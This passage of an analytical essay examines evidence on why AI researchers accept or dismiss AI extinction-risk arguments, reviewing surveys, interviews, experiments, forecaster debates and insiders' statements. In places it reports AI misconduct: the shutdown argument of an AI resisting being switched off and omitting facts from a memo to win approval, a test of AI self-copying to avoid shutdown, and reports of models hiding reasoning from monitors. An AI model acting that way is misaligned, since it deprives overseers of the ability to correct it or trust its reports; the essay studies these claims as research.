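Academic culture complicates the comparison further. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes a meeting in October 2026 where academics were more reluctant than other participants to speculate about the future. The field had gained a bad reputation during the "AI winters", when its earlier promises failed, and academics responded by emphasising rigorous results over predictions. An academic who learned this caution might give a low estimate of extinction risk because the evidence is speculative, and would probably be just as cautious about a forecast that AI will end disease. A survey could check this by asking for both forecasts.

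Researchers' answers vary with their backgrounds in ways that have no obvious connection to how much they have invested in AI. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. Companies and universities may employ different proportions of these groups, so a simple comparison of employers could reflect who works there rather than how the work affects them.

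Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Identity threat could explain this if defensive researchers avoid the subject and so never learn how strong the arguments are. But respondents' opinions may have come first and affected how much they thought about the subject, as with the link between familiarity and concern in Field's survey.

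To learn more, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, for example by recording doctoral students' estimates of AI risk before they chose jobs and again two years later. If those who joined AI companies became less worried than classmates who had started with the same estimates, a tendency for less worried students to choose those jobs could not explain the difference. Identity threat would still be only one possible explanation, alongside conformity, share options and what the new employees had learned about the systems at work.

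### The reasons people give

Another approach is to examine where the arguments of worried and unworried people diverge. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, does this for guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews about science and technology. In the September 2026 version, several language models together identify each speaker's conclusions and the premises behind them, including those the speaker took for granted. They also sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

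The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers compared each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, the figure was 37%, so people who sound opposed on that subject often don't contradict each other.

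The disputes over existential risk were mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from failures. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligent system safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because software that can rewrite itself would have to stay free of serious errors indefinitely. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures appearing along the way, such as AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AIs as a spam filter blocks junk email.

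Optimists and pessimists also relied on a similar mix of premises within each topic. This suggests that much of their disagreement could be honest, since two people can accept the same facts and values and still reach opposite conclusions about events that nobody has seen. But the podcast's guests are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and the models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions in the interviews. Values were the premises that speakers most often left unstated, so the analysis relies most on inference where a personal commitment might show.

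Koçak, Puranam and Truong make no claims about why speakers argue as they do, and they say that the reasons people express need not be the ones that produced their opinions. If Kunda is right that motivated reasoners still need a respectable case, forecasts can easily supply one, because no listener can check them. Fridman's guests are unlikely to say that an argument must be wrong because it would make their life's work shameful. A sceptic's prediction of slow progress and effective countermeasures is therefore weak evidence of whether the sceptic is defensive. A pessimist's forecast is also weak evidence of whether the pessimist enjoys feeling that they have seen a danger others missed.

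The method could show more if it compared each speaker's forecasts across topics. A researcher might predict rapid progress when discussing cures for disease, but slow progress when discussing loss of control. The researcher may be adjusting the forecast to suit the conclusion, or may have a good explanation, such as that medicine needs less general ability than escaping human control does. An interviewer could ask the researcher to explain the difference.

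## What happened when AI researchers were given the arguments

Surveys of AI researchers' beliefs don't show how they respond to AI risk arguments. Between 2022 and 2024, three studies presented these arguments to AI researchers, and a fourth brought sceptical forecasters together with people worried about AI. In one study, about half the researchers later said the conversation had affected their beliefs. In the two studies that measured opinions before and after, hardly anybody's views changed much. None of the four tested self-affirmation, and none could have detected an effect as small as self-affirmation usually has on how people respond to health messages.

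### Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five had submitted papers the year before to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Gates hoped to draw more AI researchers into AI safety, and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes which of those interviewed were receptive.

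Gates put two arguments to the researchers, using an imaginary AI chief executive as the example. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Designers who want the AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone have to express that goal mathematically, which is hard. The shutdown argument was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or limiting it. If it needed approval from a person who wanted only a one-page memo, it could get that approval by leaving things out of the memo.

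Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument called that one valid. These counts are generous because they include anyone who accepted an argument even once. At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another. They may have been changing their minds, or being polite to an interviewer who clearly took the argument seriously, but they were not refusing to think about it.

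Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them. Some replied that people have conflicting aims too, and that this limits how bad the problem can be. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design a system's objective that way and that people or other AI systems would supervise the system. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI.

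Either a defensive researcher or an honest sceptic could have raised any of these objections. Many researchers also assumed that companies or governments were handling the risks. That belief is convenient for someone who wants to keep working undisturbed, but people also assume that companies and governments are handling aircraft safety, and they are usually right.

Some of the reasons are weaker now than when they were given. Of the researchers who expected AI that could replace every human job, only about a third thought it might arrive within 50 years. Others said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems before working on it. They could now at least examine the experiments on deception and self-preservation that Uuk and colleagues reviewed.

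Gates found that researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written. They also tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). If identity threat were the main obstacle, the most successful researchers should instead have been the hardest to persuade. But Gates compared many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so either result could be due to chance. Academics and industry researchers barely differed.

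Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The 51% may overstate how many researchers were persuaded, because the question allowed only a yes or a no and did not ask which way their beliefs had moved. A researcher who became more confident that the arguments were wrong could truthfully have answered yes. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. The pattern was reversed for the shutdown argument, with 54% of those who had accepted it and about 47% of the rest reporting a lasting effect, so the differences may be noise. Gates had also made the case in person before asking whether it had worked, which may have encouraged kind answers.

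During the interviews, Gates often did not ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so. Of the 58 who answered the question, 24 (41%) said yes. If nobody else had changed their mind, the share among all interviewees would be 25%. Gates also tended not to ask sceptics whether they would work on alignment. These omissions matter because frustrated sceptics are the people a study of defensiveness most needs to hear from. The follow-up email avoided this problem, since it went to everyone except 11 people who had already agreed to share their transcripts.

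None of the 13 people who expressed interest in alignment research during the interview were among the 12 who reported doing something new. With numbers this small, that could be chance. Some people may also have said they were interested because it was an easy way to end the conversation agreeably.

### Which texts researchers liked

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked roughly 28 researchers, randomly selected from authors at leading conferences, to work through eight essays and talks, which took about three and a half hours. They rated each item on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the overall ranking and the order in which everyone received the items.

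| Rank | Item | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent Arguments About Alignment" | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 |
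| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current Work in AI Alignment" | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning" | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | 4 |

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material that machine learning researchers write for their colleagues. In their comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

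This is the closest thing to a comparison of affirming and alarming presentations among AI researchers, and it fits the advice to speak to them as colleagues. But it cannot show which feature of the texts mattered. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher who writes technically and makes a milder claim than Carlsmith, a philosopher who argues directly that AI could end human control. Participants could see who wrote each text, so they might have preferred Steinhardt's because of his standing, his style or his conclusion. His standing cannot fully explain the preference, because Christiano is also a prominent machine learning researcher and his text came sixth.

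The fixed order may also have affected the ranking. Carlsmith's talk and then Cotra's essay came immediately after Steinhardt's posts, which participants liked best, so participants may have rated them lower by comparison.

The differences at the top of the ranking are also small. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4. A reader of the study calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. That figure is approximate because the calculation treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, when the same people gave both.

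Participants may have liked a text without finding its conclusion probable. Another reader noted that the best-liked pieces were less direct about existential risk, and asked how much each piece had changed participants' estimates of that risk. The published ratings do not show this. A third reader objected that the study seemed to assume that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work.

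### Field's four texts

In a survey published in January 2025, Field randomly assigned 111 experts to read one of four short passages. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading it. Three passages were warnings: Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and Bill Joy's older essay on the dangers of technology, which focuses on technologies other than AI. The fourth, used as the control, was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

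After reading, participants were slightly less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned, but neither change was statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's emotional narrative produced much the same response as the *WIRED* article. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing, though his reputation may have helped.

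Some participants explained what they disliked. One wrote that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another complained that the author had extrapolated from a graph, because, he insisted, nobody can use trends to predict the future. Taken literally, that would also rule out most planning in the computer industry. If he accepts trend lines that show chips getting cheaper, he is holding the warning to a stricter standard. But the survey had no question about this, and he may have meant only that this particular trend was unreliable.

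Field suggests that views did not change because people "may both be defensive" and find it hard to revise a whole outlook. His survey also found unfamiliarity with AI safety research, which he suspects causes much of the scepticism.

The correlations behind the second suggestion are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks and at −0.30 with the belief that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the first belief and 9% in the second.

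Familiarity with "the AI alignment problem", the most basic concept on the list, was almost unrelated to either belief (−0.10 and −0.12), which fits poorly with the idea that sceptics have just never heard the argument. Familiarity with the specialised terms predicted concern better, perhaps because people who know them already belong to the AI safety community. Familiarity with Markov random fields, a statistical tool with no connection to AI safety, predicted agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about, and did so about as strongly (0.28). Concluding from this that worry comes from not knowing enough machine learning would be no more justified than concluding from the other results that scepticism comes from not knowing enough about AI safety.

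Field's experiment could have helped to separate defensiveness from unfamiliarity, but he had too few readers to divide them by familiarity. A clear explanation should persuade the least informed people most if sceptics lack information, whereas if they are defensive, it should do little to persuade people whose work it threatens, even those who know little about the subject. The passage also took under five minutes to read, so it may not have taught anyone very much.

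Grace and colleagues report that AI researchers rated the problem described in Russell's essay as more important, more urgent and harder to solve in 2023 than in 2016. Progress in AI over those seven years may have changed researchers' views when reading a short passage did not, although different people answered the two surveys.

### Newcomers and experts at a public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much familiarity with the subject can matter. It compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The table leaves out one person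 who had never heard of the subject.

| How much people had already heard about AI risk | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what Bayes' rule predicts, since people who have already weighed an argument have no reason to count it again. People at every level of familiarity with the arguments started with similar estimates of the risk, averaging about 50%, so these experts were hardly in denial about the danger, even though the fact that none of them became more worried could look defensive on its own.

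The ten experts might also have been unusual. Even if each had been as likely to raise their estimate as the people who had heard a great deal, there would have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. They rated their own expertise, which was in arguments about AI risk, not in training AI models. Only eight people in the sample were academics other than students.

Newcomers moved towards the book's position even though its title is a very blunt warning. This agrees with the experiments on other subjects that found no backfire effect. However, the audience had chosen to come and had no particular reason to feel accused, so engineers from an AI company might have reacted differently. Attendees also filled in the second questionnaire just after hearing Soares speak, there was no control group, and Soares was helping to evaluate his own talk.

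### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

Longer discussion might change minds even if short passages are too weak to do so. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that tried this in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics had earlier given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other specialists whom staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, had recommended.

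The participants debated online for eight weeks and met in pairs by video every fortnight. In these calls they had to summarise each other's views, then look for future events that might change their minds. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

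At the beginning and end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The last column of the table shows how far the median estimate moved.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.20 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |

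In percentage points, the concerned group seems to have moved 250 times as far as the sceptics. Odds are a fairer measure when groups start so far apart. In odds, the concerned group still moved a little more, but neither group moved much. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

Even these changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species survived the arrival of humans. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

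Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side listed them. The sceptics knew the concerned group's arguments about instrumental convergence and commercial pressure. The concerned group knew that sceptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be very hard. But people can list an argument without understanding it well, and a few participants complained that their opponents had missed the point.

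The two sides agreed on a lot despite their different estimates. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

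The two groups reasoned differently in reaching these forecasts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. One of the most promising tests the two groups found was whether evaluators would discover, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

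Identity threat is a poor explanation for the sceptics' resistance. Nine of the 11 were superforecasters, and only two were specialists in a relevant field. If people who do not build AI can spend 80 hours on the arguments in a cooperative setting and barely change their views, an AI researcher's continued doubt after a one-hour talk requires no special explanation. The superforecasters might have had their own pride at stake, though, since the concerned group was asking them to abandon methods that had earned them their reputation. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement came from such motives.

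They also found that each group would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. People might be conforming, or they might reasonably infer that colleagues whose judgement they trust have found new evidence. If the finding holds for AI researchers, a respected sceptic changing their mind might persuade more of them than any rewording of the argument.

The sceptics expected slow change, but AI has already improved at mathematics faster than forecasters predicted. The project recruited its sceptics from a forecasting tournament held the year before, in which superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to give both groups' estimates for 2100 somewhat less weight, but a forecaster can misjudge the pace of progress in mathematics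 and still be right that extinction is unlikely.

### How small an effect these studies could detect

A study that finds no significant effect is informative only if it would probably have found one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

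n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and d is the effect size. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Only 87 of Field's 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Rearranging the formula gives √(15.7 / 22), so a comparison between two texts could reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, that is a full point on a five-point scale, and few passages of a page or two change opinions that much.

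The average effect of self-affirmation on acceptance of health messages is 0.17 standard deviations. An experiment with 22 people per group would have had about a 9% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two texts. Field improved these odds by asking for opinions both before and after the reading. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, for example, adjusting for the earlier answers would reduce the smallest detectable effect from 0.84 to about 0.6, which is still much larger than most messages achieve. His result therefore rules out a dramatic difference between the texts but provides almost no evidence about a modest one.

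Larger experiments on AI researchers are possible. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe its largest model was conscious. Between 168 and 179 were randomly assigned to each of three versions of the scenario. On a scale from −2 (oppose) to 2 (support), the average answer was −0.60 in the version without safeguards and 0.54 in the version with them, a difference of about one standard deviation. AI researchers can evidently respond strongly to a change in what a text describes.

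That scenario was not about loss of control, and adding safeguards changes the facts rather than the tone. With about 160 usable answers in each group, the experiment could detect effects of about 0.31 or larger. It would have needed about 540 people per group to detect an effect of 0.17. No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested different presentations of an AI risk argument on AI researchers at close to that scale.

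### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would randomly assign AI researchers to an affirming or a neutral essay, and then to a strong or a weak AI risk argument. The two arguments would share a conclusion and a style. The strong one need not be correct, but the weak one would contain an error that sceptical and worried researchers had both recognised in a pilot study.

Everyone would rate the argument and estimate the probability of catastrophe. The possible effects of the affirming essay would then look different.

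| What the affirming essay does | Rating of the strong argument | Rating of the weak argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because there is no defensiveness to relieve | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Relieves defensiveness | Higher | Unchanged |
| Makes people more agreeable | Higher | Higher |
| Makes people read less carefully | Lower | Higher |

Including a weak argument helps the experimenter tell whether affirmation reduces defensiveness or just makes people more agreeable, but it requires more participants. The experimenter has to measure the effect of affirmation for each argument, then the difference between those effects. All four averages add random error to that difference, so the number of participants needed in each cell doubles to about 31.4 / d².

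| Size of the difference (d) | Two groups, strong argument only | Four cells, strong and weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 540 per group, 1,085 in all | 1,085 per cell, 4,340 in all |
| 0.34 | 136 per group, 271 in all | 271 per cell, 1,085 in all |
| 0.50 | 63 per group, 125 in all | 125 per cell, 500 in all |
| 0.84 | 22 per group, 44 in all | 44 per cell, 178 in all |

If affirmation raised ratings of the strong argument by 0.17 and did nothing for the weak one, the experiment would need about 4,340 AI researchers. AI Impacts reports in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* that its largest survey had 2,778 respondents. The University College London survey came close, with a little over 4,000, but its team asked researchers for their opinions and did not assign them to write essays. Grace and colleagues offered participants $50 each and had a 15% response rate. With the same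 payment and response rate, an experimenter would have to invite about 29,000 people and pay participants about $217,000 in total.

With the 2,778 respondents of 2023 divided among four cells, an experimenter could have detected an effect of affirmation as small as 0.17 on the strong argument, but a difference in effect between the two arguments only if it was about 0.21 or larger. The experimenter might therefore have learned that affirmation worked without learning why.

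A cheaper way to gain precision would be to ask for researchers' estimates several weeks earlier, in a general survey about the future of AI. If those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them would cut the required sample roughly in half, to about 2,200. The delay would also help hide the connection between the survey, the essay and the argument. But some people would drop out between stages, and if the most threatened researchers left when they saw the subject, the experiment would lose the people it was designed to study. The experimenter should therefore count how many people leave each experimental group after they see the argument.

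The estimates would be best analysed as odds, because averaging percentage points would hide most of the change among researchers who start with low estimates.

Even an experiment with 4,340 people might be inconclusive. If the estimated difference were zero, the experimenter could rule out an average difference of more than about 0.12 standard deviations, but the essay might have been too weak to have an effect. To test this, the experimenter could give some participants a threatening health message instead of the AI argument. If the essay made participants more receptive to the health message but not to the AI risk argument, a weak essay would be a less likely explanation.

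The experiment would also leave open the question that campaigners care about most, whether an affirming presentation persuades better than a confrontational one, since everyone would read the argument in the same tone. To test that, an experimenter could give AI researchers two versions of an essay with identical claims and evidence, adding a few sentences to one version that accuse its readers of recklessness. This would need about 540 readers per version, only a quarter as many people as the affirmation experiment.

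## What AI researchers say about their own resistance, and the same charge against the worried

No one has run a large experiment on defensiveness among AI researchers, so the closest evidence is what they write about themselves. Bengio has described turning away from the risk argument partly because it was painful. But in 2026, many people who build AI said that it could kill everyone and kept building it, which is hard to call denial. Critics have also accused people who warn about AI of having motives of their own.

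### Bengio's account of changing his mind

In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied saying this and explained what had troubled him. For most of a career that began in 1986, he treated AI as pure science and ignored its possible harms because the results were so far from human ability. When companies took up deep learning, he thought more about its effects on society, but mainly about the benefits.

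He then read a draft of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument that an AI system might not do what people intended, but did not fully absorb what it implied for his feelings or his career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He also had reasons to think the problem could wait. Human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries off, the systems in his lab were too incompetent to seem threatening, and it was hard to design safety mechanisms for future machines that might work quite differently from those systems.

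When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4, released the following March, was better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. His own papers had argued that existing methods lacked something, yet OpenAI had probably made the improvement just by using more computing power and more or better training. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years. He signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, began reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

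Bengio's account suggests that self-image helped him set Russell's argument aside in 2019 and made its conclusion painful in 2023. But he attributes his change of mind to what the new systems could do. He can't have changed his mind because the argument became less threatening to his view of his work, since shorter timelines made it more threatening.

His 2019 reaction, as he describes it, is also closer to avoidance than to defensive reasoning. He accepted much of Russell's argument, rather than judging it too harshly, and thought about other things. Looking for ChatGPT's failures seems more defensive, but a specialist in machine reasoning would probably test any new system that way, and he changed his mind within months. Even without a career at stake, a scientist who expected human-level AI in 2100 could have read the book, agreed with it and gone back to work.

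### What memory can establish

Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that reading the argument was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He is a good authority on what he read and how it felt, so the argument threatened at least one eminent researcher's view of himself. Without such testimony, that threat would be only an assumption in the identity-threat explanation.

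Bengio is a weaker authority on what caused his beliefs. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Bengio may likewise have set Russell's argument aside for a more ordinary reason than self-protection, such as being busy with other work.

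Hindsight makes this harder to judge. Bengio now thinks his earlier view was wrong, and people more readily look for a psychological cause when they are explaining a mistake. A researcher who had moved from worry to doubt might just as sincerely blame the worry on pessimistic friends. People who have changed their minds are also the most likely to write about overcoming a bias, because those who are still defensive may not know it and those who never were have no such experience to describe.

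Retelling can also make a confession stronger. Alexander quotes Bengio as saying he "regretted his life's work". Bengio does not say that in his essay, although the *New York Times* reported a similar regret from Hinton.

### Others who considered the argument

Hinton's explanation for his change of mind resembles Bengio's. He told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had once thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. When people used to ask how he could work on something so dangerous, he would paraphrase the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remark that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". That answer suggests he was motivated more by curiosity than by a need to see himself as good. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their agreement is therefore more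 informative than if one had persuaded the other, although both were reacting to the same systems.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, examined his own doubts in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepted that progress had been spectacular and asked why he still didn't believe the full doom scenario. He first considered whether he was "too much of an academic conformist", but thought this unlikely because he had published opinions far more likely to get him into trouble. He also doubted that intelligence and good aims are as independent as the risk argument requires.

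Aaronson's self-examination is no more reliable than Bengio's, but it shows that a researcher can look for a bias in himself and remain sceptical. He also said that he might accept as much as a 2% risk of existential catastrophe for what AI could offer. Someone who thinks like this may believe the risk is real and carry on with AI research because he considers it worth taking.

Bengio gives an older example of people agreeing on a risk but differing about the response. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and prepare.

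Marcus says he took the details of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seriously when he reviewed it, but remained unconvinced. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but objects that nobody has explained in any detail how a superintelligent system with a motive to harm people could kill them all. A wish to defend the AI industry can't explain his scepticism, because he thinks that helping OpenAI and Anthropic to grow may turn out to be one of humanity's worst mistakes.

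### Builders who accept the risk

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. In his announcement, reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), he said that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

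Less than an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. In his post, which Marcus reproduces, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

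By July, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

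None of this measures how many employees expect a catastrophe. Mills's sources were anonymous and may have spoken because they were alarmed. An employee might also consider a model unsafe to release because criminals could use it for hacking, or sign the letter without expecting extinction. But it does show that people who build AI can accept the risk argument, as Coxon and Hubinger do, which is evidence against the idea that identity threat makes acceptance nearly impossible.

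Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, their calm in interviews may reflect discretion rather than denial.

New evidence may explain much of the alarm. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models in September. Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Like Bengio in 2023, these employees seem to have become more worried as they watched the systems improve.

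The argument may never have threatened some builders' identity. Alexander points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer can accept the risk argument and feel better about the job. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, notes that Anthropic has tried to present itself as the careful company. Its employees may therefore resemble the biologists of 1974, who could warn about their own experiments and think well of themselves for doing so.

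### Why worried builders keep building

Thompson (2026) asked in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* why people at AI companies build something they think could destroy the world. One answer is that their acceptance of the danger is another form of denial. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) describes "implicit" denial, in which people accept the danger but don't act on it. But if researchers are in denial whether they reject the argument or accept it and stay in the job, hardly any of them could count as evidence against the theory. It is more useful to ask what different explanations predict.

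| Explanation | Belief about the danger | What worried staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | They think it is small | Dispute the argument and carry on |
| Cognitive dissonance | They may think it is large | Find reasons for staying after they take the job |
| Belief that they can help | They think it is large | Move to safety work, and leave if it seems useless |
| Incentives | They may think it is large | Stay while pay and shares make it worthwhile |

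Cognitive dissonance explains Hubinger's position better than denial does, since he gives a high estimate of the risk in public. A person who thinks "this could kill everyone" and "I am helping to build it" can relieve the discomfort by rejecting the first thought, resigning, or adding a third thought, such as "it will be safer if I am here". Marcus suspects something similar when he says that many insiders have found justifications for carrying on.

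But dissonance theory predicts that an engineer with millions of dollars in shares should feel less need for a noble reason to stay than a modestly paid academic. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been interesting. The students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable, supposedly because $20 was enough to justify the lie. The theory is also less secure than it once seemed. When 39 laboratories tested a related procedure for a 2024 study, people who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than people who did not.

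A researcher's belief that she can help could also be correct. Suppose an alignment researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that her work lowers this by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, she would save 8,000 lives on average by staying. A high estimate of the danger is therefore not in itself a reason to resign, because the choice depends on whether the danger would be greater with her or without her.

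But no one can measure a one-in-a-million effect, or even be sure that it reduces the danger. If her presence makes the company look more responsible and helps it recruit, she may increase the danger by the same amount. This uncertainty makes wishful thinking easy. Identity threat may affect builders' answers to "Am I making things better?" more than their answers to "Is AI dangerous?"

Incentives matter too. According to Alexander, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Most people would hesitate to do that, whatever they believed. Anthropic's stock market listing offers a test of whether shares are keeping worried staff in their jobs. If they are, departures should rise once employees can sell them. Selling should make less difference if staff stay because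 they think they can help.

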